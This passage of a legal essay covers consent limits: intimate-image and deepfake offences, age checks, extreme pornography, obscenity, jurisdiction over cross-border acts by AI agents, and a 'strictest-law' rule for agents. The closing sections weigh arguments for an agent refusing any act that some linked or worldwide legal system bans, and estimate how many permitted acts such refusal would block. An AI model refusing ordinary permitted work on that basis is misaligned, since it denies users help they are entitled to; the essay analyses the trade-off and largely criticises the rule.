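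The prosecution has less to prove in England and Wales. Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, *Sharing or threatening to share intimate photograph or film*, makes it an offence to share an intimate image of someone who does not consent, unless the sharer reasonably believes that the person does. The sharer need not intend or cause any harm, but can plead a reasonable excuse. Consent may be specific or "general consent covering the particular act of sharing". Whether the sharer's belief was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the sharer took to find out whether the person consented.

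Since February 2026 it has also been an offence in England and Wales to create a realistic intimate fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added both offences. *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult* again allows consent to be general or specific. A man in Leeds who asks a forger in Manila for such a fake commits an offence even if the forger never makes it, and *Sexual Offences*, Part 1 of the 2003 Act, makes the forger's location irrelevant. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, notes that Scotland and Northern Ireland have no creation offence yet.

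Since 29 June 2026, it has also been an offence under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to make or supply a program or service "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", punishable by up to three years in prison. Consent matters only as part of a defence, which requires the supplier to prove that it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool on anyone who had not consented. An app that digitally undresses people in photographs is therefore unlawful unless its supplier can prove that defence, even if many of its customers upload only pictures of themselves.

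The European Union's new ban is similar but requires a stricter form of consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must cover making or altering the material itself. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

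A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban can therefore cover general image generators. A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses the system, breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a man who fakes a picture of his former girlfriend at home falls under national criminal law instead.

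A law's wording on consent can decide a case. Suppose an adult performer signs a contract that lets a studio use her likeness in any AI video. In England, that general consent probably covers each video. Under the European ban, the studio would have to show that she explicitly agreed to the generation of each video, and a blanket clause looks too vague for that. American federal law would apply only to publishing the videos, not to making them.

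The US Take It Down Act does not protect people who voluntarily exposed "what is depicted." A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), points out that this phrase could mean the person's body or the sexual activity, not the particular image. On that reading, anyone who has ever published intimate content would lose the Act's protection, even against a video forged by a stranger. Reading the phrase as the particular image seems better for forgeries, because a person cannot have voluntarily exposed a scene that never took place, but the statute should have made this plain.

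An AI agent is badly placed to judge whether the person depicted consented, because it normally hears only from the user. A message such as "she's fine with it" is some evidence of consent, but a human illustrator who relied on a stranger's word for it would be taking a serious risk. An English court would want to know what else the user did to find out. Under the European regulation, systems designed for such images are expected to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

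### Objections to the image laws

Few people defend a right to publish intimate pictures of an unwilling person, so critics focus on how the rules work. The American Act requires platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Its exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal rules. A platform that deletes lawful material in good faith is immune, while one that wrongly keeps an image up risks action by the Federal Trade Commission. These incentives suggest that critics are right to expect platforms to delete images before checking whether they have to.

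Supporters reply that an intimate image can spread online in a day, so a slow and careful procedure protects nobody. Britain adopted the same 48-hour deadline in 2026 but lets platforms refuse a request if they consider that the content is not an illegal intimate image or that the complainant is neither its subject nor acting for her. This safeguard is modest, but it does little harm to victims.

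The European Union answers the free-expression objection in the regulation's recitals, which describe the ban as closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows consensual images, and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose providers. The regulation permits changing the background of an existing nude photograph, but not making the person look more exposed. The ban is closely tailored, but providers will have to guess what counts as a reasonable safeguard until regulators and courts decide some cases.

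### The adult viewer

Whether a viewer's consent counts depends mainly on age, as pressure and deception are rarely at issue. In Britain, a seventeen-year-old may lawfully have sex, but a website must not let her watch pornography, even if she wants to. The law places this duty on the provider, which does not know her age unless it checks.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that allow pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling children from adults, if they have a significant number of users in the United Kingdom or target that market. The main duties took effect in July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts methods such as photo identification, credit-card checks and facial age estimation, but not a box that visitors tick to say they are eighteen. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

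In the United States, the dispute has been constitutional. A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a First Amendment right to see much of this material. In 2004, the Supreme Court applied its most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to a federal law with a similar aim. Under that test, the government must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling purpose.

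In *Free Speech Coalition v Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. Justice Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that this power includes the ordinary means of checking age, and that adults have no right to avoid a check. He concluded that the law therefore burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that requiring adults to identify themselves before they can view protected speech burdens that speech directly. She would have applied strict scrutiny, although she accepted that the law might have survived it.

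A website that checks a visitor's age, or its contractor, may keep a record, and a leak could tie the visitor's name to their sexual tastes. Supporters compare these checks to showing a driving licence in a sex shop, but a shop assistant glances at the licence and hands it back. Systems that confirm a visitor's age without passing on their identity reduce the privacy risk, and are a better answer to the objection than the comparison with shops.

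AI agents create a new difficulty for age checks. If an agent uses an adult's login to fetch pornography on request, the website has checked the account holder's age, but the person making the request may be a child. The agent should at least treat signs that a child is using the account as a reason to stop.

### When performers' consent is not enough

Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess an "extreme" pornographic image. The image must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must explicitly and realistically show one of a list of acts, such as an act that threatens someone's life or is likely to cause serious injury to the breasts or genitals. Possessing such an image is an offence even if the performers are all willing adults and the scene is staged. Scotland has a similar offence.

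Consent plays a small role in a defence for people who took part. They may keep an image of themselves if nobody suffered "non-consensual harm", which includes harm to which a person cannot legally consent. The rule in *Brown* on consensual injury therefore limits what couples may film as well as what they may do. A stranger who downloads the same film cannot use the defence, even if the performers freely agreed.

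In the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Parliament extended this approach to pornography that shows strangulation or suffocation. Possession will carry up to two years in prison and publication up to five. Prosecutors will not have to prove that the image is grossly offensive, as they must for extreme pornography. The offences were not yet in force in late August 2026. Once they are, platforms will have to block users in the United Kingdom from seeing such material, according to Scottish Legal News' *Porn featuring choking to be banned under new UK law*.

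The defence for participants differs between England and Scotland. In England, the couple in the film may keep the film if the act involved no non-consensual harm, whereas in Scotland they may keep it only if no strangulation actually took place. Two people in Carlisle who film a real but harmless and consensual act could therefore rely on the defence there, but could lose it if they took the film to Dumfries, in Scotland.

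The same Act will criminalise pornography that shows sex between close relatives, including adult actors who only pretend to be related, unless the pretence is fanciful. It also lets ministers require websites to verify that performers are adults and agree to publication, and to deal with consent that a performer later withdraws. These checks would do more to protect performers than a ban on particular scenes, because performers can be coerced into filming ordinary sex too.

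Critics usually object that these offences punish people for looking at things that other people may lawfully do. The government partly conceded this in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), accepting, when it explained the penalty for possession, that much of the material will not show an unlawful act. Supporters of the ban reply that such pornography teaches young viewers to regard a dangerous practice as normal. If they are right, the performers' consent is irrelevant, because the people harmed are the viewers' partners. The argument needs evidence that the images change behaviour, and that is much harder to establish than the danger of strangulation.

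English law has become more permissive elsewhere. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 bans publishing material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience. Since 2019, prosecutors' guidance has advised against charges where the material shows lawful acts between consenting adults, involves no serious harm or link to other crime, and is unlikely to reach children. Consent therefore matters under this older, vaguer law mainly because of prosecution policy.

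### Obscenity and the local community

In the United States, the First Amendment does not protect obscene material. Under *Miller v California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex. The work must depict or describe sexual conduct, as the applicable law defines it, in a patently offensive way. As a whole, it must also lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Jurors apply their own community's standards to prurience and offensiveness, but judge the work's value as a reasonable person would, wherever they live.

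This test does not consider consent. The Supreme Court decided *Paris Adult Theatre I v Slaton* on the same day as *Miller*. The case concerned an Atlanta cinema that showed pornographic films to adults who had paid to see them. Five of the nine justices held that a state may ban obscene films even for a willing audience, to protect the quality of life in the community and the tone of its commerce. This reasoning is close to Devlin's moralism. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that nobody had defined obscenity clearly enough to give fair warning, and that the state's interest in what consenting adults watch could not justify the harm to free speech.

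Adults may keep obscene material at home under *Stanley v Georgia* (1969), except for material involving children. The US Supreme Court has refused to extend this protection to transporting obscene material, even for someone's private use. Federal law on transporting it now covers the internet, so an AI agent that fetches an obscene file or emails it to the user's friend is transporting it and falls outside that protection.

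*Miller* assumed that a seller knows which towns it sells to. Two appeal courts have disagreed about which standard applies to a website or email that can reach every town at once. In *United States v Kilbride* (2009), two men had sent pornographic spam across the country. The Ninth Circuit held that jurors in internet cases must apply a national standard, because a local one would let the least tolerant community decide what everyone could publish. It still upheld the convictions because the law was so unclear at the time of the trial that the judge's instructions were not a plain error.

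In *United States v Little* (2010), prosecutors tried a California pornographer in Tampa, Florida, over DVDs and website trailers that reached the city. The performers were adults and the customers wanted the films. The Eleventh Circuit declined to follow *Kilbride* and approved the use of local standards. Its opinion was unpublished, so it does not bind later panels, and the Supreme Court has not settled the conflict.

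The Ninth Circuit's worry about intolerant places is sound, but jurors cannot know the national standard it chose as a remedy. A juror from Tampa has some idea of what Tampa tolerates but can only guess about America as a whole, and in *Miller* the Supreme Court had described the search for a national standard as futile. Defenders of local standards say that a publisher can keep its material out of strict places. Location checks have made this easier than it was in 2010, but publishers still have no map of which counties would convict. Federal prosecutors now bring few obscenity cases that involve only adults, so the risk for a publisher is small but hard to calculate.

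### Countries that ban pornography

Some countries ban pornography without distinguishing acceptable pornography from obscenity. Indonesia's 2008 law on pornography forbids people to make or distribute it, and defines it to include writing, cartoons, animation and conversation. The law also forbids anyone to appear in pornography deliberately or by their own consent. A woman's consent to appear in a film can therefore make her an offender as well as the publisher, whereas in England it can protect the publisher.

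China punishes producing and distributing obscene material but generally does not treat private viewing as a crime. South Korea also bans distributing pornography, but an adult who watches lawful acts between adults usually commits no offence. In both countries, as with gambling in India, the supplier bears most of the legal risk.

Free-expression objections are strongest against total bans, which make no exception for willing adults and can be broad enough to cover serious fiction or sexual health advice. Governments defend these bans by appealing to religion, public morals or the protection of the family. A liberal will not accept these reasons, but the American cinema case rests on similar ones, so the disagreement is partly about how far a community may restrict sexual content on such grounds.

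### When nobody real appears

AI systems can produce sexual images and stories in which no real person appears, so there is nobody to ask for consent. Laws that protect the person depicted usually don't apply to this material. The American Act requires an identifiable individual, the English creation offence requires another person whom the image purports to show, and the recitals to the European regulation expressly exclude material without identifiable people. If an invented face resembles a real woman closely enough for others to recognise her, she may be identifiable, although a user who had never heard of her would hardly have acted intentionally.

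Age checks still apply, because they protect the viewer. Ofcom has said that services with AI tools that can generate pornography must use them. The British duties exempt content that consists only of text, so a chatbot may write an explicit story without an age check but would need one to illustrate it. The Texas law depends on whether sexual material makes up more than one-third of a site's content. A general-purpose assistant would fall well below that threshold, while a dedicated erotic image site could exceed it with invented characters alone, because the statute covers simulated and animated material.

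Britain's offences on extreme and strangulation pornography depend on whether the people look real. A photorealistic AI image can therefore be illegal to possess even though no performer existed, and the defence for participants cannot apply because nobody participated. These offences do not cover a drawing that no reasonable person would mistake for real people, or a written description of the same scene.

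American obscenity law makes no exception for words. In *Kaplan v California* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a book without pictures could be obscene. If an agent writes an explicit story for a user in San Francisco and sends it to the user's friend in Tampa, a Florida jury could in theory decide whether the story is obscene, although a prosecution over a story about adults would be very unusual.

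The case for punishing wholly fictional material is weaker than the case for protecting real people, because no one depicted is harmed. Supporters have to argue from the effect on viewers or from public morals. They can add that realistic fakes make it harder for police to find images of real abuse, but that argument does not apply to stories.

In September 2025, a court in Shanghai, China, convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit because its chatbot exchanged sexual messages with paying users. The users had asked for these exchanges, and no other person took part in them. The developers appealed.

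## Whose law reaches an act that an AI agent carries out across borders?

The developers of Alien Chat ran their business in China, so Chinese law clearly applied to them. An AI agent's work, however, often involves several countries. A user may type a request in one, a server may process it in another, and a shop or clinic may fulfil it in a third. Each country may have grounds to apply its own criminal law, and international law rarely requires them to settle on a single country's law.

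### Grounds for applying a law

Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its law to particular people or conduct. Its main basis is territory. A state may punish a crime that begins or ends on its territory, even if the rest takes place abroad. If a man shoots across a border and kills someone on the other side, both countries may try him for murder.

Crimes committed by telephone or computer are harder to place in one country, so courts ask how much of the crime happened at home. In Libman v The Queen (1985), salespeople in Toronto telephoned Americans and persuaded them to buy almost worthless shares, and the buyers sent their money to Central America. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Canada could try the organiser because the fraud had a "real and substantial link" with the country. In R v Sheppard (2010), two men in England published racially inflammatory writing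 on a website whose server was in California. England's Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because they had prepared and uploaded the material in England, mainly for British readers.

The effects ground goes further because it covers conduct that took place entirely abroad but caused harm at home. In 1945, an American appeal court relied on it against a foreign aluminium cartel whose members had agreed abroad to restrict imports into the United States. Other governments have often objected when the United States has used this ground. Their objection is stronger online, where a publication can have some effect in almost every country.

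States may also regulate their own citizens abroad. Singapore and South Korea do this for cannabis, even where local law permits it. Germany generally applies its criminal law to a German's conduct abroad only if the conduct is also an offence there. A Singaporean limit on consent therefore applies to Singaporeans abroad in some cases where a similar German limit would not apply to Germans.

Some states claim authority because the victim is their citizen. French criminal law can apply to a foreigner who commits an offence punishable by prison against a French person abroad. A piercer in Berlin who injures a willing French client could in principle come under French law, even if the client is satisfied with the result. For all but the gravest crimes, however, French prosecutors first need a complaint from the victim or the victim's heirs, or an official report from the country where the act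 took place. A satisfied client is unlikely to complain, though the family might if the client died.

The last two grounds matter less here. The protective principle lets a state punish foreigners who threaten its basic functions from abroad, for example by forging its currency. Universal jurisdiction covers crimes such as piracy and torture, which any state may punish wherever they happen. A few states extend it to other crimes, as Germany does with the unauthorised distribution of narcotics.

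### Several criminal laws at once

A court that hears a private dispute may apply another country's law, but criminal courts almost never do. Chief Justice Marshall of the United States Supreme Court wrote in The Antelope (1825), "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." For example, an Ontario judge will not convict anyone under Singapore's drug laws, and a Singapore judge will not acquit a citizen merely because what he did was legal in Ontario.

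No general rule assigns an act to a single country's criminal law, so the laws of several countries can apply to the same act. A trial in one country does not necessarily prevent a second trial in another. The main United Nations treaty on civil rights forbids trying a person twice for the same offence, but the committee that monitors the treaty interprets this as forbidding only a second trial in the same state. The Schengen countries of Europe have agreed to extend the ban to trials in each other's courts.

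### Authority to make law and power to enforce it

A state can often forbid conduct that it has no means of stopping. In the leading case, the Lotus (1927), a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey could prosecute the French officer of the watch when he arrived in Istanbul. It also held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Singapore may forbid its citizens to smoke cannabis in Toronto, but it would need Canada's permission to send police there to test them.

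A state that wants to try someone who is abroad usually has to ask for extradition. Most extradition laws require double criminality: the conduct must be a crime in both the requesting and the requested country. Courts normally compare the conduct and ignore the name of the offence. In Norris v United States (2008), American prosecutors wanted to try a British businessman for fixing prices. The House of Lords held that Britain could not extradite him on that charge, because price-fixing by itself had not been a crime in Britain at the time. The Americans eventually obtained his extradition for obstructing their investigation, which was a crime in both countries.

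European Union members have relaxed this requirement among themselves. For 32 types of serious offence, including murder and grievous bodily injury, a court that receives a European arrest warrant does not check whether the conduct is also a crime in its own country. Belgium, which permits euthanasia, has legislated that lawful euthanasia does not count as murder for this purpose.

Double criminality protects people only while they stay out of the country that wants to prosecute them, so it does not help a traveller who flies home to that country. It is also of little use in assessing the risk to a company, because companies cannot be extradited. States put pressure on foreign companies through their local offices, staff, bank accounts and customers. Courts are much less willing to help a foreign state apply such pressure. Svantesson notes in *AI and Private International Law* that states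 readily make broad claims of jurisdiction but are reluctant to recognise and enforce each other's judgments. An agent's developer may therefore be subject to many laws that nobody can enforce against it.

### What courts have decided about online acts

The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) is the best-known early attempt to apply one country's law to a website in another. LICRA, a French anti-racist group, and a Jewish students' union had sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi objects on its American auction site. Yahoo argued that its servers were in the United States, that it mainly addressed Americans, and that the First Amendment would prevent enforcement there. The judge accepted that the site was aimed mainly at Americans but thought such objects could interest anyone. Displaying them in France was an offence and harmed the groups that had sued. Yahoo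 also knew it was reaching French users, because it showed them advertisements in French.

Yahoo had also argued that it could not identify French users. Three court-appointed experts estimated that it could locate over 70 per cent of them from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Many of the rest used AOL, whose customers in France appeared to be in Virginia, or services that hid their addresses. The experts considered asking these users to declare their nationality. The judge gave Yahoo three months to block French access or face a fine, which Religion News Service (2000) reported as $13,000 a day.

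Yahoo then asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable. A federal judge in California did so in 2001, on First Amendment grounds, according to *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, a case summary from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). An appeal court ordered Yahoo's action dismissed in 2006, but no majority of its eleven judges agreed on the reason. Three thought the dispute premature, and three thought the Californian court had no power over the French groups. The decision therefore left open whether an American court would have enforced the fine. By then Yahoo had banned most Nazi items from its auctions.

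Dow Jones, an American publisher, made the argument about servers more fully before the High Court of Australia in *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002). Joseph Gutnick, a businessman in the state of Victoria, said that an article on one of Dow Jones's subscription sites had defamed him there. Dow Jones replied that it had published the article in New Jersey, where its servers were. Otherwise, it said, a publisher would have to consider the law of every country.

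The judges rejected this. They reasoned that defamation law deals with damage to reputation, which occurs where somebody reads the article. They also doubted that a server rule would provide as much certainty as it seemed to, since a publisher may keep servers in two countries and a reader cannot tell which one responded. That doubt is stronger for an AI agent, whose provider may move requests between data centres from minute to minute. The court said that publishers need to be able to predict which laws will apply, but that more than one law can apply, since "certainty does not necessarily mean singularity".

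*Gutnick* says that the place where the defendant acted will usually be very important for wrongs such as negligence, where the quality of the defendant's conduct is critical. It therefore does not establish that the place of harm always counts most. An AI agent's careless booking of the wrong procedure is closer to negligence than to defamation.

Neither case decided whether a court may control what a company does for users in other countries. Svantesson (2024) discusses this question as the "scope of jurisdiction" in *Global content orders*, an analysis of the Australian dispute with X. Courts differ widely in their answers.

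In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order that Google remove a distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. A small technology company had accused the distributor of relabelling its product and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. The distributor ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of the distributor's web pages from search results on google.ca, but it moved the material to new pages. The majority held that an order limited to Canadian search results would not have worked, because buyers abroad could still have found the sites. If the order required Google to break another country's law, Google could ask the Canadian courts to change it. The dissenting judges agreed that the lower court had the power to make the order but thought it should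 not have done so, partly because the order was temporary in form but permanent in practice.

At Google's request, a federal court in California soon ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to change the order, but a judge refused in 2018. The American ruling did not forbid Google from removing the websites, so Google could still comply with Canadian law without breaking American law.

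The Court of Justice of the European Union was more cautious in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), which concerned the right to have a search engine remove certain links from the results for one's name. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such links from every version of its search engine. The court held that European law requires removal only from the versions for member states, along with measures that at least seriously discourage users in the Union from reaching the links through other versions. National authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

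In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sought worldwide removal of an eleven-second video of a man stabbing a bishop in a Sydney church. X had agreed to geoblock 65 posts containing the video, which means withholding them from users who appear to be in Australia. The Commissioner objected in the Federal Court of Australia that Australians could still watch it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and that only removing it for everyone would stop them.

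Justice Kennett agreed that the statute protected everybody physically in Australia, whatever their internet address suggested, but the statute required only "reasonable" steps. He thought parliament would have needed much clearer words to let an Australian official decide what the whole world could see. Such a power would conflict with the "comity of nations", the respect that states owe each other's authority. Experts on American law for both sides agreed that no American court would enforce the order. He therefore refused to extend the temporary injunction. The Commissioner dropped the case in June 2024, according to the Federal Court of Australia's case file, so the ruling remains provisional.

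The Canadian and Australian results conflict less than they appear to. Most countries forbid a trader to pass off a competitor's product as its own, so a worldwide order against this overrides few foreign choices. Countries disagree much more about violent footage. They also disagree about consent, so a worldwide order to stop an agent from booking tongue splitting, for example, would be hard to defend. The Australian judge accepted geoblocking even though some users could evade it, and the judge in Paris did not require Yahoo to close its auctions to Americans.

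These cases also concern material that people anywhere can find, whereas an agent usually acts for one user with one counterparty. Svantesson contrasts an email from Greece to Malta about someone in Australia, which involves three countries' laws, with a post to friends in a hundred countries. A booking is more like the email. The company behind the agent is in a worse position because it handles millions of such bookings. It could face what Svantesson calls "hyper regulation", where the applicable laws are too complex to comply with and there is a real risk that some of them will be enforced.

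### The places and the people

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists places whose law an AI system might follow, including the locations of its servers, developer, deployer and user, and of the people its actions affect. The counterparty's location belongs on the list too, because the counterparty, such as a shop or clinic, often performs the act that the law forbids. In the table, "developer" means the company that trained the model and "deployer" means the company that offers the agent to users. One company may be both, and the user is often the affected person.

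| Place | What connects the act to it | Who could be liable there |
|---|---|---|
| User | The user gives the instruction, and often receives the result | The user; the deployer, if it helps with an offence or breaks a rule on serving local customers |
| Affected person | The injury, death or exposure happens there | Whoever causes it, and sometimes those who helped from abroad |
| Counterparty | It accepts the order and performs the service | The counterparty; the user and deployer as helpers |
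| Deployer | Its staff, offices and money are there | The deployer, and managers who knew |
| Developer | It designed and trained the model there | The developer, mainly under rules on AI or defective products |
| Server | The software runs there | Usually nobody for that reason alone, though British gambling law requires a licence for equipment in the country |

The agent is missing from the last column because it is not a legal person. An older criminal law doctrine may fill part of the gap. Someone who commits a crime through an "innocent agent", such as a child or an unsuspecting courier, is guilty as if he had done the act himself. A user who knowingly directs software to do something illegal seems to be in much the same position.

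The deployer's position is less clear. Most of the offences involved require knowledge or intention, and normally no employee knows about a particular booking. Courts have not settled when a company counts as knowing what its agent has read in a user's messages. Regulatory duties can apply without that knowledge, and some apply across borders. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act can cover a provider or deployer outside the Union if people use the system's output in the Union. Svantesson thinks this may go further than the legislators intended. He gives the example of a foreign AI system that generates sounds for music software, some of which ends up in Europe.

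Citizenship is the only link in these cases that is not a place, and it is easy to overlook because a user's location does not reveal it.

### Three test cases

The prohibitions in the three cases below depend, in turn, on the user's citizenship, the counterparty's location and the user's location. In all three, the deployer is an American company whose servers are in the United States.

A 30-year-old Singapore citizen on a long visit to Toronto asks the agent to order ten grams of cannabis from a licensed shop for delivery to his flat. The agent can read his travel bookings, which include his passport details.

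Canadian law applies because everything relevant to the sale happens in Canada, and that law permits the sale. Singapore's law also applies because the buyer is a Singaporean citizen, but he breaks it only when he smokes the cannabis, not when he orders it. American drug law has little bearing on the order because no cannabis enters the United States, though that could change if he asked for delivery across the border in Buffalo.

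Under Singapore's rule on helping with drug offences abroad, a deployer with no staff in Singapore probably runs little risk, but one that managed the service from an office there would have to take the rule seriously. The user faces the most risk, though he is fairly safe while he stays in Toronto because Canada's extradition law requires conduct that would also be criminal in Canada. If he lands at Changi Airport, Singapore's officers can test him for drugs without Canada's help.

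**Tongue splitting in England.** An adult in Berlin asks the agent to book a tongue splitting at a studio in Manchester and pay the deposit. The studio's website shows that the practitioner has no medical training.

German law would probably accept the customer's consent, so it gives the agent no obvious reason to refuse. English law would not, and it applies because the practitioner will cut the tongue in England. The practitioner is not the only possible defendant. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person who helps with an offence, believing that someone will commit it, can be guilty even if nobody commits it. The Act covers help from anywhere in the world if the helper knows or believes that the offence might take place in England or Wales. A human assistant who had read the studio's website and understood English law could therefore commit an English offence by helping from Berlin.

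The same could be true of the deployer, if a court found that anyone there had the necessary belief. Even the customer may not be safe from prosecution, since some of the men prosecuted in *Brown* were convicted of aiding assaults on themselves, though charges against a tongue-splitting customer would be surprising. England would also struggle to extradite a human helper from Germany if German law permitted the procedure, but it could arrest the practitioner without foreign help.

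A woman in Bristol with motor neurone disease has less than a year to live. She asks the agent to complete an application to a Swiss assisted-dying association, attach her medical records, submit it and pay the membership fee. Her messages make her purpose clear.

She commits no offence by asking, because the English offence concerns assisting another person's suicide. A friend who did the paperwork at her home would risk prosecution, as Daniel James's parents did. Swiss law would matter mainly if the deployer earned a commission on the application.

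It is harder to say whether English law reaches an American deployer. The request, the records and the woman are all in England, and under *Sheppard* a foreign server does not by itself put a crime beyond English law. But the defendants in *Sheppard* were also in England. A deployer whose staff are all in California could argue that it gave its help there, and no English court appears to have decided the point for an AI agent. Prosecutors would also have to show that the company intended to assist a suicide. If a British subsidiary sold and supported the agent, it would be much easier to establish the territorial link and enforce any penalty.

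## Should an agent apply the strictest law?

An agent that faces several countries' laws at once could avoid choosing between them by doing only what all of them allow. Under this strictest-law rule, a ban in one legal system rules out an act even if every other system allows it.

The rule has two versions. Under the worldwide version, an agent may act only if every legal system would allow the act if it took place there. The linked version considers only systems with a real link to the act. A system has such a link if its law covers the act by its own terms and it has a recognised ground for applying that law, such as territory or citizenship. If a woman in Lisbon asks an agent to order wine from a nearby shop, the linked version allows the order, but the worldwide version forbids it because some countries ban alcohol.

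### The case for the rule

The main attraction of applying the strictest law is legal safety. Even when several criminal laws apply to the same act, an agent that acts only if all of them permit it should never violate any of them.

An agent that applies the strictest law in the world also doesn't need to know where anyone is, which location checks cannot always establish. A user betting from Utah gains nothing by pretending to be in Nevada, because the answer is the same everywhere. A rule that applies only the strictest law among the places linked to a case is easier to evade, since a user can lie about the facts that create the link or choose a clinic in a more permissive country. Choosing a more permissive place is often legitimate, though, as when a patient from another state uses Oregon's assisted dying law.

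Another argument for applying the strictest law is that wrongly refusing a booking usually causes delay or annoyance, while wrongly booking an operation may contribute to a permanent injury. If wrongful help does 99 times as much harm as wrongful refusal, refusing is better whenever the chance that helping would be wrong exceeds 1 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A ban in one foreign country might be enough evidence to put the chance above 1 per cent, but probably not above 50 per cent, so the argument supports caution about permanent injuries much better than caution about small bets. It also assumes that the ban is evidence of danger, and a ban based on religious doctrine is little evidence that the user will get hurt.

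### Companies that follow one demanding law

Some companies already apply one jurisdiction's strict law everywhere. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would give customers worldwide the main rights in the European Union's data protection law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of European standards through such decisions the "Brussels effect". She argues that one condition for this effect is that a company finds a single standard cheaper than several.

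*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes a similar "California Effect" for AI. California's AI rules apply based on where users are, so a company in London or Tokyo must follow them if it serves Californians. One of these laws covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users.

Adopting European privacy law everywhere only partly resembles applying the strictest law. A company that does so follows one large market's law and does not add every other country's bans. Privacy law also tends to give users more control, whereas limits on consent take choices away. Bradford's condition is also doubtful for AI agents, because software can treat users in Lisbon and Riyadh differently at little cost.

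AI developers already vary their terms by jurisdiction to some extent. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Meta has separate AI terms for Brazil. Under Meta's general terms, users may not upload images of people from Illinois or Texas unless they have legal authority to consent. Mistral, a French developer, instead uses one definition of data protection law that covers both European and Californian rules.

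Following the strictest law may not be enough for compliance. In *SCITUS*, a preprint from a Canadian consultancy promoting its own compliance framework, Etemad (2026) warns that organisations which meet only the strictest requirements may miss duties specific to one jurisdiction. For example, a company could pass the strictest impact assessment in Canada and still fail to tell people in Quebec that a computer had made a decision about them.

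### How quickly the permitted acts run out

Suppose that each of 20 legal systems bars an act with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 allow it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so an agent that applies the strictest law must refuse nearly two thirds of acts. With three systems, a more realistic number for the linked version, the agent could still do about 86 per cent. With 195, roughly the number of countries, it could do about one act in 22,000.

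The figure of 36 per cent assumes, for illustration, that each system's bans are independent of the others'. Countries copy each other's statutes, inherit colonial codes and join the same drug treaties, so their bans overlap more than this assumption implies. If all 20 systems barred exactly the same acts, the agent could do 95 per cent of acts. The true figure is probably between 36 and 95 per cent, and it would vary with the subject.

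An agent's misreadings of the law add up in the same way. If it checks 20 laws for each act and wrongly sees a ban in 1 per cent of the permissive laws it reads, it would refuse about 18 per cent of the acts that all 20 allow, assuming the errors are independent.

For consensual injury, there may be no single strictest country whose law an agent could follow, because courts apply different kinds of tests. England is stricter than Germany about shallow cuts but can be more lenient about strangulation. An agent that respected both countries' limits would follow a code that is stricter than either country's and that no parliament has passed. If it applied the strictest-law rule worldwide, it would not have to check location, but it would have to find out much more about the act itself, because it would need the facts for every country's test.

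### Exporting every ban

The laws on sex between consenting adults of the same sex show how much the worldwide version would forbid. ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations, counted 65 United Nations member states that criminalised it in May 2026, about a third of them, in its update *Pride Month*. Stewart (2026), in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*, also counted 65 on 18 November, using a separately compiled list. Between the two dates, Niger introduced a ban and Trinidad and Tobago's ended. Stewart includes Indonesia, where only some regions have such laws, but under the worldwide version a ban in one of those regions would be enough for an agent to treat the conduct as forbidden everywhere.

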